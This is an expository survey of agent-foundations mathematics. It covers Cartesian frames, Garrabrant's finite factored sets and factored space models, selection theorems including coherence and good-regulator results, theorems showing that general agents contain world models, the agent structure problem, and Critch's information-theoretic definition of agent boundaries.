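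An agent can observe *S* if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when *S* is true and the second when *S* is false. The person in the table can't observe the rain, because no row stands for "umbrella only if it rains". Adding that row and its opposite, "umbrella only if it's sunny", makes the rain observable.

It follows that no agent can observe something it controls, where observing something means being able to base a choice on it, not just looking at it. To observe whether they were carrying an umbrella, the person would need an option that amounts to "carry one if I'm not carrying one, and don't if I am", which is impossible. An agent with complete control over the world therefore observes nothing.

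*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, is mainly about redrawing the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose two teammates choose *x* and *y*, their opponents choose *z*, and the resulting world is *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*). A frame for the team has the pairs (*x*, *y*) as its rows and *z* as its columns. A frame for the first player has *x* as its rows and the pairs (*y*, *z*) as its columns, because the teammate is then part of the environment. The function *f* is the same in both. Moving a choice from the agent to the environment is called externalizing, and the reverse is internalizing. An agent can also be made smaller by committing not to use some of its rows, as when a driver rules out the country road. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent, in their sense, comes from a commitment followed by externalizing part of the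 remaining choice.

Frames can also change the level of description. In one example, a person may ask for chocolate and otherwise gets an apple or an orange, depending on what is available. If the worlds differ only in how much the person enjoys the snack, and the person enjoys both fruits equally, four environments reduce to two, one where chocolate is available and one where it is not.

Each Cartesian frame on its own is as dualistic as AIXI, since it sharply separates agent from environment. The theory adds a precise account of how different ways of dividing the same world are related. It gives no criterion for which parts of the world should have a frame, because it assumes from the start that something can choose. It also lacks probabilities, and Garrabrant later judged that it mostly failed to capture time.

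### Factoring a set of possible worlds

Judea Pearl's standard mathematical treatment of causal order represents variables as points in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and can sometimes infer the direction of the arrows from statistics alone. In the talk transcribed as MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant praised this as the greatest advance in our understanding of time since Einstein, but said Pearl was "kind of cheating". Pearl's method starts from a list of variables that someone has to choose, and sound reasoning can start from the wrong list, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom.

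Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts from a finite set *S* of possible worlds and treats every partition of *S* into groups as a variable. Each partition corresponds to a question about which world is the actual one. A factorization is a set of questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. For the numbers 0 to 3, "Is it less than 2?" and "Is it even?" form a factorization. A set of four elements has four factorizations and a set of eight has 1,681, but a set of seven has only the trivial one, which consists of the single question "Which element is it?"

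A finite factored set is a pair (*S*, *B*), where *B* is a factorization of *S* and its members are called factors. Three definitions do most of the work:

- The *history* of a variable *X*, written *h*(*X*), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine *X*.
- *X* and *Y* are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- *X* is *before* *Y* if *h*(*X*) is contained in *h*(*Y*), and *strictly before* if *h*(*Y*) also contains something else.

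The factors are like independent sources of randomness, and one variable comes before another if it depends on only some of the sources the other depends on. Garrabrant compares this to relativity, where the past of an earlier event lies inside the past of a later one.

Conditioning on a third variable can link factors that were separate. If two coins are known to have landed the same way, the result of one determines the other, so the history of each result now includes both coins. *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* if, for each value of *Z*, their histories conditional on that value are disjoint.

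The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects these definitions to statistics. *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* if and only if

$$P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z) = P(x \cap y \cap z)\,P(z)$$

for all values *x*, *y* and *z* and every probability distribution *P* that makes the factors independent. The equation is the usual condition for independence given *Z*. One direction is intuitive, since variables that draw on separate sources can't carry information about each other. For the other, Garrabrant writes each probability as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values. If the equation holds for every distribution, the polynomials on its two sides must be identical, and comparing their irreducible factors shows that *X* and *Y* share no source.

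### Which bit came first?

The theorem makes it possible to infer time order from a distribution. Suppose many trials of some process each produce two bits, with these frequencies:

| First bit *X* | Second bit *Y* | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 |

Let *V* be the variable that records whether the bits match. They match 90% of the time whether the first bit, *X*, is 0 (0.63 out of 0.70) or 1 (0.27 out of 0.30), so *V* is independent of *X*. Unless this independence is a coincidence, the two are orthogonal in the structure that produced the data.

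That is enough to put the bits in order. *Y* and *V* together determine *X*, so every factor in *h*(*X*) must belong to *h*(*Y*) or *h*(*V*). Because *X* and *V* are orthogonal, their histories share no factors, so all of *h*(*X*) lies in *h*(*Y*). The same argument with *X* and *V* swapped shows that *h*(*V*) lies in *h*(*Y*) too. Since *V* varies, *h*(*V*) contains at least one factor, and that factor isn't in *h*(*X*). So *h*(*X*) is a strict subset of *h*(*Y*), which means the first bit comes strictly before the second. This holds in every factored set that fits the orthogonality data, including those with hidden factors.

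The reverse order, in which the second bit comes first, is possible but contrived. The second bit would equal 1 in 34% of trials, and the first would match it about 95% of the time when the second bit is 0 and 79% of the time when it is 1. These numbers would have to be tuned to one another to make matching independent of the first bit. The original order needs only two unrelated numbers, the 30% chance that the first bit is 1 and the 90% chance that the second bit copies it.

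Causal graphs can't determine the order from *X* and *Y* alone, because an arrow in either direction fits any distribution of two variables. If someone also supplied *V*, a standard method that assumes no hidden common causes would draw arrows from *X* and *V* into *Y*, giving the same order as Garrabrant. Factored sets have an advantage here because nobody has to think of *V*. It is one of the 15 partitions of the four outcomes, and the theory covers all of them.

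| | Pearl's causal graphs | Finite factored sets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A chosen list of variables | A set of outcomes and all its partitions |
| Underlying structure | Arrows between variables | Independent factors |
| *X* is before *Y* if | A path of arrows leads from *X* to *Y* | *Y*'s history contains *X*'s |
| *X* and *Y* are independent if | They have no common ancestor | They have no common factor |

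Garrabrant acknowledges that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that his can't, which he attributes to Pearl's extra assumptions about the variables. The two-bit argument also requires the second bit to copy 0s and 1s equally reliably. Otherwise, *V* would not be independent of *X*, and the argument would give no order.

The same inference can be applied to concepts instead of time. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented predicates such as "grue" to ask why some concepts suit reasoning better than others. In Garrabrant's version, a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. One could describe it by number and colour, or by number and "bleen", which means either a blue 0 or a green 1. Number and colour are primitive, and bleen is derived from them, just as the second bit is derived from the first bit and the match. This partly answers the question behind natural abstractions,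 of what makes one set of concepts better than another.

### Why deterministic relations matter

Pearl's method of inference fails if a graph includes all 15 partitions as variables, because many of them are functions of others. Garrabrant cares about this because he thinks agents are full of deterministic relations.

In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, the interviewer, Filan, describes a Go player who predicts what will follow a move and then plays it. If the prediction is a function of what actually happens, a causal graph would need arrows from the outcome to the prediction, from the prediction to the move, and from the move back to the outcome. Causal graphs don't allow such loops. Garrabrant answers that the prediction is a coarse version of the outcome, with less detail. In a factored set, a coarse version of a variable is never later than the detailed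 version, because any factors that determine the detailed version also determine the coarse one. The prediction can therefore come before the move, and the move before the full outcome.

Filan objected that predictions can be wrong, in which case they aren't functions of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but said that determinism is still useful in high-level models. Two calculators working on the same sum aren't really perfectly linked, but a sensible model would usually treat them as if they were. This is a reasonable defence of the idealisation, but the ordering argument still doesn't work for a player who often predicts badly.

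Garrabrant was not sure that determinism was his real disagreement with Pearl. He also suggested "variable non-realism", the view that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. On this view, if *X* and *X′* always have the same value, it makes no sense to ask which of them *Y* responds to. A causal graph requires an answer, because an arrow into *Y* has to start at a particular variable.

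### Factored space models

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) presents the theory in the language of mainstream causality research. It begins with an example of where graphs fail. Let *X* be a long list of measurements, *Y* their average, and *Z* the average plus some random noise. Someone who knows the average learns nothing more about *Z* from the individual measurements. The average also adds nothing for someone who already knows the measurements, because they can calculate it. Yet *Z* depends on the measurements and the average taken together.

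No causal graph can represent all three facts. Under d-separation, the test for reading independence off a graph, the first two facts would imply that *Z* is independent of both *X* and *Y*. In ordinary probability, that implication doesn't hold when one variable is a function of another. This problem affects any model that includes two levels of description, such as a gas's temperature and the energies of its particles.

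A factored space model represents the set of underlying possibilities as a product of finite sets, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, each with its own independent source of randomness. A variable is any function on Ω, and one such function gives what an observer sees. Histories and time order work as before, and orthogonality is now called structural independence.

Any causal graph can become a factored space model. The model has one factor for each variable and each combination of values its direct causes can take. If a binary variable *X* causes a binary variable *Y*, the three factors are the value of *X*, the value *Y* takes if *X* is 0, and the value *Y* takes if *X* is 1. For variables in the graph, structural independence then matches d-separation exactly, and "strictly before" means "is an ancestor of". Not every factored space model can be turned back into a causal graph, so factored space models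 can represent more than graphs can.

The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are statistically independent given it in every distribution that makes the factors independent. This extends the corresponding theorem about d-separation from the variables at the nodes of a graph to any functions of them, such as the sum of two variables. Garrabrant and colleagues add that if the independence holds throughout some region of these distributions, however small, it holds in all of them.

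Structural independence is stricter than statistical independence. When two fair coins are tossed, the result of the first is statistically independent of whether they match. That independence disappears if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, because the first result then gives a little information about whether they match. The two coins remain independent of each other whatever their biases. Similarly, a message scrambled with a random key reveals nothing about the original, but the two are not structurally independent, because the scrambled text was made from the original.

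Earlier research on "causal abstraction" gives each level of description its own causal model and defines translations between the models. Factored space models put all the levels into one model, so one can ask whether a large-scale variable is independent of a small-scale one. Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in using this to interpret neural networks, whose high-level concepts are functions of many individual activations, but they don't develop the idea. They also don't define interventions, which are central to Pearl's theory, or give a method for finding a factored space from data.

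### What the tools offer embedded agents

Garrabrant ended his 2021 paper with a long list of applications and warned that some would probably be dead ends. Several were about embedded agency, and he gave definitions for three of these.

Observation can be defined without requiring an input channel. Let *A* be the agent's choice and *W* everything it cares about. The agent observes an event *E* if *A* is orthogonal to whether *E* happens, and orthogonal to *W* given that *E* doesn't happen. Such an agent can safely act as if *E* were true, because its choice has no effect on *E* and, if *E* is false, no effect on anything it cares about.

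This definition explains what is odd about two puzzles that infra-Bayesianism also addresses. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees the money but doesn't observe it in this sense, because its choice influences what the predictor put there. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice has no effect on the coin, but its willingness to pay after heads determines what it wins after tails, so it doesn't observe the coin either. The definition doesn't specify what the agent should do in either problem.

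Factored sets also give a clear meaning to some counterfactuals, because one can change the value of one factor and leave the rest alone. Counterfactuals about other variables can be ambiguous. In the two-bit example, "What if the second bit had been 1?" could mean changing the first bit or changing whether the bits match. Garrabrant thinks this is why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. He also showed that a Cartesian frame is in effect a factored set with two factors, the agent and the environment, and a function from their combinations to worlds. The later theory thus keeps much of the earlier one and adds an account of time.

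Garrabrant also defined conditional time, in which *X* comes before *Y* given an event if *X*'s history given that event is contained in *Y*'s. He thought this might help where time seems to run in different directions at different levels of description, but he wasn't sure it had any philosophical importance.

His more ambitious hopes remained sketches. He proposed to resolve the loops in decision-making by treating an agent's model as a coarse version of its future, but proved no theorem about such an agent. Three years later, *Factored space models* developed the mathematics of variables at different levels, but it had only a few sentences on agents, suggesting that the theory might help with systems that refer to themselves and systems best described in terms of their goals.

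Another hope was to find a causal order among mathematical facts, using the probabilities a reasoner assigns before working them out. Garrabrant identified a specific obstacle in the pattern formed by two fair coins and a variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, but the three can't all be orthogonal to one another. By the argument from the two-bit example, the history of each would lie inside the history of another, but orthogonality requires those histories to be disjoint. Garrabrant expects such patterns to be common among a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements. Demski later gave the same pattern as an example of data with no good condensation.

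The difficulty is more general. Inferring orthogonality from independence requires assuming that the independence isn't a coincidence, and probabilities of exactly one half produce many such coincidences. A reasoner who divides its belief equally between possibilities it knows nothing about will assign these probabilities all the time. Garrabrant told Filan that he had a fragment of a solution, which would add symmetries to the factored set.

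Inference from data is also limited in practice, because it works best when someone can repeat the same trial "an obnoxious number of times", in Garrabrant's words, and an agent with only one history can rarely do that. He also left open whether any algorithm can decide, in general, if a given time order follows from a list of orthogonality facts. He thought it might be possible to infer time without any independence at all. A model with *n* two-valued factors has only *n* adjustable probabilities, so it can't produce every distribution over more than *n* + 1 possible observations, and this restriction is evidence about the structure.

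The restriction to finite sets is hard to remove. Suppose the set contains all infinite strings of bits, with one factor for each bit. Whether a string is all 0s and whether it is all 1s both depend on every bit, so the two questions shouldn't count as orthogonal. But in any distribution with independent bits, at least one of these strings has probability zero, so the questions are statistically independent and the fundamental theorem fails. Some histories also don't exist. One can tell whether a string contains finitely many 1s without looking at the first ten bits, or the first thousand, so there is no smallest set of bits that determines the answer. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem still holds if there are finitely many factors, each with any number of values. He wanted an infinite version partly to describe continuous time and physics, but factored space models are also finite.

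Few people have built on these tools, and most of them had some connection to Garrabrant. In the 2021 talk transcribed in *Finite Factored Sets*, Ramana Kumar said he was formalising the results in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs, as he had already done for Cartesian frames. Matthias Mayer recast the theory in its 2024 form and found a more elegant proof of the main theorem. Magdalena Wache worked out how the theory relates to causal graphs and wrote most of the 2024 paper. Eisenstat had contributed some of the ideas that led to the theory. Demski's ILIAD paper drew on both Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, and he plans to switch from partitions to variables defined as functions, a change already made in *Factored space models*.

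## Selection theorems

Cartesian frames and factored sets can describe an agent once someone has picked it out, but they don't show what kinds of agents are likely to arise. John Wentworth took up that question in *Selection Theorems* (2021). Evolution, markets and the training of neural networks all select for systems that do well. Wentworth proposed proving what properties the selected systems must have, rather than designing an ideal agent.

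### The form of the theorems

A selection theorem describes the structure of systems that do well in a given class of environments under a given selection pressure, which determines what counts as doing well. Wentworth calls this structure the agent's "type signature", a programming term for the kinds of data that a function takes as input and returns as output. An agent's type signature covers what parts it has, what passes between them and the outside world, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. A selection theorem doesn't have to mention selection if it shows that any system without the structure does worse than some other system, since selection should then favor the better one.

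Animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and Wentworth asks whether this could become a general theorem about agents.

A reader who reviewed the proposal compared its aim to a classic result about sorting. Ten items can be in 3,628,800 different orders. In the worst case, each comparison of two items rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons, whatever the program or computer. A good selection theorem would also apply to any agent under a given selection pressure, whatever its architecture.

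Wentworth expected that most early theorems would each cover one aspect of agents, and that their core ideas would eventually be unified in a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency". He counted several older results as selection theorems, including the coherence arguments of decision theory and the good regulator theorem of cybernetics.

### Coherence arguments and incomplete preferences

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays for a cherry, then for a banana, then for an apple. It has an apple again but has lost three cents. Inconsistent beliefs are costly too. An agent that thinks rain and no rain are each 60% likely will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

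Coherence theorems generalise these cases. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Under the theorems' assumptions, any strategy that isn't dominated is equivalent to maximising expected utility, with beliefs that follow Bayes' law. The selection pressure is the loss of resources, the environments are bets on outcomes specified in advance, and the resulting structure is a utility function and a probability distribution.

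One of the assumptions is that preferences are complete, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between a job in Paris and a job in Berlin may have no preference, and still have none if the Paris job comes with an extra $100. A person who was exactly indifferent would choose Paris for the extra $100, so this person's preferences are incomplete. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give Berlin the same utility as both versions of the Paris job, although the person prefers the version with the extra $100.

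Such a person might swap the better Paris job for Berlin, then Berlin for the ordinary Paris job, and end up $100 worse off. They can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up. Having moved to Berlin, they would refuse the ordinary Paris job. Their strategy isn't dominated, yet they still have no fixed utility function. A defender of the coherence argument can reply that after the first swap they act as if they preferred Berlin to the ordinary Paris job, so they acquire the missing preferences over time. But which preferences they acquire depends on the order of the offers, whereas an ordinary utility function over jobs doesn't depend on history.

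Wentworth reached a similar conclusion after failing to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. A committee of two might accept a swap only if at least one member gains and neither loses. One member ranks the better Paris job first, the ordinary Paris job second and Berlin last. The other ranks Berlin first, then the better Paris job, then the ordinary one. Together they have the incomplete preferences described above, and nobody can exploit them. Wentworth's version of the theorem allows agents to have internal state, such as a memory of what they hold. It implies only that their goals are Pareto optimal over several utility functions, meaning that no alternative is better by one of these functions without being worse by another. This weaker conclusion applies to more systems.

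Another limitation of coherence theorems, even where their assumptions hold, is that the beliefs they assign to an agent only describe its choices and need not reflect anything it has learned about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues observed in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

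### The good regulator theorem and its repair

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seemed to fill this gap. Its slogan was that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their regulator sees the system's state and chooses an action, and a good one makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. They interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

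Richens and colleagues object that the mapping may be trivial, and refer to Wentworth's discussion of the problem. Someone who carries an umbrella every day stays dry in any weather, and by this definition their habit is a model of the weather.

Wentworth named his repair the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. His regulator sees only evidence about the system, stores a summary of that evidence in memory, and only later learns what task it has to perform. It must then act on the summary, without going back to the evidence. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows the best action in every task is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states, given the evidence. This is because when two pieces of evidence lead to different distributions, some task calls for a different action after each. A regulator that stored the same summary for both would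 choose the wrong action after at least one of them.

How much the regulator must remember depends on the tasks. Suppose it reads a barometer in the morning and bets in the afternoon on whether it will rain. If all the bets are at even odds, it only has to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds could be anything, it has to remember the probability itself.

This is much closer to what people mean by a model. But the theorem requires perfect performance and assumes that the regulator interprets its evidence correctly. It also determines what information the memory holds, but not how the memory is organised.

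### Robust agents

Two theorems from Google DeepMind replaced the assumption of perfect performance with a limit on regret. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that still do well when their environment changes. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and a change either sets one variable to a chosen value or transforms it by a rule that ignores the others. The agent knows which change has occurred and makes a single decision.

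If the agent decides optimally under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, one can infer from its decisions the causal relationships and probabilities of every variable that affects its utility. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable alters the spread of the payoffs but not their average.

For example, an observer could work out the chance of rain from an agent's bets. The agent wins $1 for correctly betting on whether it will rain, and the true chance of rain is 80%. The observer tells the agent that with probability *q* the weather will take its natural course, and that otherwise something will force it to stay dry. Rain now has a probability of 0.8*q*, so an optimal agent bets on rain only when *q* is above 0.625. An observer who doesn't know the chance of rain can vary *q*, note where the bet changes, and calculate the chance as 0.5/0.625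 = 0.8. Repeating this while fixing other variables, such as air pressure, would reveal which of them affect the rain.

For an agent with a small amount of regret, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. The main limitation is that the result covers only decisions that affect the payoff directly, not through changes to the environment. It therefore applies to a bet on the weather but not to a robot moving around a room.

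### General agents

*General agents contain world models* considers an agent that pursues a wide range of goals in a fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees which one it is in, the rules never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

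Let *p* be the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can use the agent's choices to construct an estimate *p̂* with

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For example, if the true probability is one half and the agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. With up to 10,001 subgoals, it is within 0.01.

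The extraction works by offering the agent bets on its own actions. Suppose a robot's attempts to step forward on ice succeed 70% of the time. The observer gives it a goal that it can satisfy by attempting the step ten times and succeeding either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these options, and an optimal robot picks the more likely one. As the observer raises *r* from 0 to 10, the robot switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" at *r* = 7, the median number of successes. The observer can infer that the chance of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow the range. The observer can do the same for every state, action and outcome. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less certain.

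Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need this knowledge. They just need to know which action is most likely to work on the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bounds on the probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average regret stayed low.

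*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In this theorem, a world model is a set of approximate transition probabilities, and an agent "contains" one if its choices determine them. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. The extracted model describes the actual environment, which may differ from what the agent believes.

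An agent needs to know more to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals. Suppose each state consists of a temperature and a pressure at the same moment. To plan for any goal, an agent needs only the probabilities of the next pair of values, which usually don't reveal whether temperature affects pressure or the reverse. It must also know which affects the other if it has to cope with someone interfering with either one.

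### What agents must remember

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't see the whole state. Two papers in early 2026 addressed this in different ways.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, kept goals that refer to the true state. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. It even covers an agent that can't tell any of the states apart, because the goals have no time limit. After committing to an option with its first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, so it only needs to know which option is more likely to succeed. It may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Showing that an agent contains a world model can therefore imply very little about its ability to find its way around the world.

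Cifuentes also found simpler goals for testing deterministic agents. If an action succeeds with probability *p*, the observer can ask the agent to choose between *r* successes in a row and *s* failures in a row. The choice indicates which of *p*ʳ and (1 − *p*)ˢ is larger. Enough of these comparisons estimate *p* with an error that shrinks like log *n*/*n*, faster than 1/√*n*.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) used bets about future observations instead, and required good performance only on average. If the better side of a bet wins 80% of the time, an agent that picks the worse side with probability *w* wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6*w*, which is a fraction 0.75*w* below the best possible. If the average shortfall on such bets is 3%, the agent picks the worse side only 4% of the time. It can't do this if its memory treats many histories that call for opposite bets as the same.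 This extends the reasoning behind Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem to imperfect agents. Nayebi's theorems also confirm what the barometer example showed, that bets at even odds reveal only which outcome is more likely, and that recovering the probabilities requires bets at many different odds.

Different tests select for different structure. If the right bet changes between two regimes, the agent's memory has to keep track of the regime. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories are the same up to relabelling. This resembles the agreement between two natural latents, with shared tests in place of shared observables. Nayebi also derives a form of modularity from tests that fall into separate groups, but the theorem shows only that the memory keeps the distinctions each group requires, not that it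 stores them in separate parts.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, considered agents that don't know which environment they are in. If two mazes have identical junctions, but the way out is left in one and right in the other, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach the junction with a different memory in each. They also show how to recover local transition probabilities from memory, but only if the memory already contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a range of test goals. Their result about performance doesn't establish this assumption about the agent's internals.

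### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

These theorems concern the distinctions that an agent's choices or memory must reflect, but they don't show that the agent has one part that models the world and another that uses the model to plan. The agent structure problem is whether successful agents must be built this way. According to Dovetail's page *Agent structure problem*, Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and it became better known when Wentworth offered a bounty for progress. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth asked for a proof or disproof that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states.

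The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists every possible sequence of observations and the action a good agent would take after each. It behaves exactly like the agent but doesn't model, plan or represent goals. If the table also had entries for every goal, Richens and colleagues' method would extract the same world model from the table as from the agent, because it uses only behavior.

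Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail's work on the problem, tried with a team of six to rule out lookup tables in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). One way is to limit the length of an agent's description. If each observation is a yes or a no, a table for 100 steps needs 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) rows for the last step alone, while a program that works out what to do could be far shorter. Another is to test the system in environments that the table doesn't cover. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly argues that tables are practical only in fairly simple environments and can respond to unfamiliar inputs only by crude interpolation. The test environments must also be varied enough to require agency, because a fixed rule is sometimes sufficient. For example, always following the left-hand wall leads to the exit in a maze without loops.

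Altair hopes to define a measure of agent structure, on which a lookup table might score 0 and an ideal agent 1. The theorem would show that the score must approach 1 as systems run for longer, perform closer to the ideal, and have descriptions not much longer than an ideal agent's. Nobody has yet defined the measure, so Altair does not consider this even a conjecture. He thinks a disproof would be equally exciting. The set-up treats the agent as separate from its environment, as AIXI does, and leaves embedded agents for later.

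Alex Flint, replying to Wentworth's post, described an agent whose program is short enough to pass a limit on length. It starts with a rough plan and samples several models of the world. It then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better, and repeats the process with new samples. Flint argues that it should end up with the same plan as an agent that first forms overall beliefs and then plans, although it never stores such beliefs anywhere. Ruling it out would take some other restriction, perhaps one on computation. This agent generally needs more computation, so Flint suggests that the most efficient agents may keep modelling and planning separate.

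Flint also imagined a computer that uses an automated exploit to take over other machines, without any model or plan of its own. Another reader objected that such a computer is very unlikely to exist unless a programmer, who does have a world model, set it up. Flint answered that a single exploit is much simpler than a human, and so more likely to arise by chance. Wentworth allowed that a physical counterexample could be enough in principle, but he would first ask whether it was robust, since an exploit works only until someone patches it.

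Researchers can also look inside trained networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without being given an explicit world model. The researchers decoded plans for the squares of the board from the agent's internal state and found signs that it searched through variations on them. So training can produce something like planning that nobody built in, but one case can't show that an agent needs it to succeed.

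### One program or a common label?

Wentworth's definition covers results with little else in common. Coherence theorems come from economics and statistics, the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, and the world-model theorems from reinforcement learning and research on causality. Their assumptions differ too. Richens and colleagues avoid the rationality axioms behind coherence theorems because current AI systems violate them.

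The later world-model theorems build on the 2025 theorem. Cifuentes reuses its goals and much of its proof, Nayebi extends its extraction method to average performance, and both take up the question that Richens and colleagues left open. This looks like the cumulative work on shared puzzles that Kuhn called normal science, but most of it comes from mainstream machine learning. It is loosely linked to Wentworth's program. Nayebi adopts the name "selection theorems" and Wentworth's style of argument, while Cifuentes works at Dovetail but starts from DeepMind's theorem.

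The program also shares with infra-Bayesianism the use of regret. But Appel and Kosoy start with an algorithm and prove a limit on its regret, whereas a world-model theorem assumes a limit on regret and derives what the agent must know.

Wentworth's proposal remains distinctive in attempting to derive a whole agent, including its goals and internal architecture. The world-model theorems can't do this alone, because they take the agent's goals as given. The Pareto result for committees concerns goals but implies very little about world models. Wentworth suggested unifying two existing selection theorems, and a theorem that derived both goals and a world model from the same selection pressure would be a substantial step towards the single program he had in mind.

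## Agent boundaries and active inference

Most selection theorems start with an agent already separated from its surroundings. An observer who knew only the physical state of the world would first have to find the agent in it. A cell's membrane marks its boundary, but it is less obvious whether a company includes its contractors or a person includes their phone. Cartesian frames can represent many ways of drawing the line, but they give no reason to prefer one.

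Researchers in two fields have looked for such a reason in the flow of information. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a definition of boundaries for use in AI alignment in 2022. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues had already developed a similar definition as part of active inference, a theory of how brains perceive and act.

### The boundary as a channel

Critch's examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The viscera *V* are the inside of a living system, and the environment *E* is everything outside it. The boundary between them has a passive part *P*, which the environment mainly controls (such as what falls on the retina), and an active part *A*, which the viscera mainly control (such as the movement of a hand).

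If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the inside only through *P*, and the inside affects the environment only through *A*. Real systems leak, and Critch measures the leakage in each direction:

$$\mathrm{Infil} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$
$$\mathrm{Exfil} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \,\big|\, A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

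Here *I* is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another to someone who already knows the variables after the bar. Agg combines the values for different times, for example by averaging them. Infiltration is the information the environment gives about the system's next state beyond what the system and its perceptions already give. For example, if a country's customs posts are its passive boundary, goods smuggled in through a tunnel are infiltration.

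Suppose the environment contains a fair coin that is flipped at every step, and the boundary carries no information about the result. If the inside copies the result every time, infiltration is one bit per step. If it copies the result one time in ten and otherwise behaves randomly, it matches the coin 55% of the time, and infiltration is only about 0.007 bits per step.

A sealed box could also pass this test, so Critch adds a condition about decisions. A decision rule takes the present *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for the next *V* and *A*. The rule ignores the environment, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A living system must make decisions that keep its own rule accurate in predicting what it does, which includes keeping its boundary intact. The decisions need not be good in any other sense.

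### Safety as respect for boundaries

Critch wanted a concept more basic than preferences. An observer has to infer what someone wants from their behavior, but can in principle measure a boundary by counting bits. Critch conjectured, without proving it, that living systems with little else in common would tend to develop shared protocols for respecting boundaries.

He first applied the idea to bargaining. Theories of bargaining usually assume that each person has a fixed fallback if the talks fail. This makes sense if both people can go home and be left alone, but not if one can follow the other home. Later he reinterpreted several alignment problems in the same terms. Confining an AI means maintaining a boundary around it, and an AI that accepts correction opens its boundary to the people correcting it. He also compared a well-behaved AI to an electrician, who may change a customer's house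 only by making the repairs the customer asked for.

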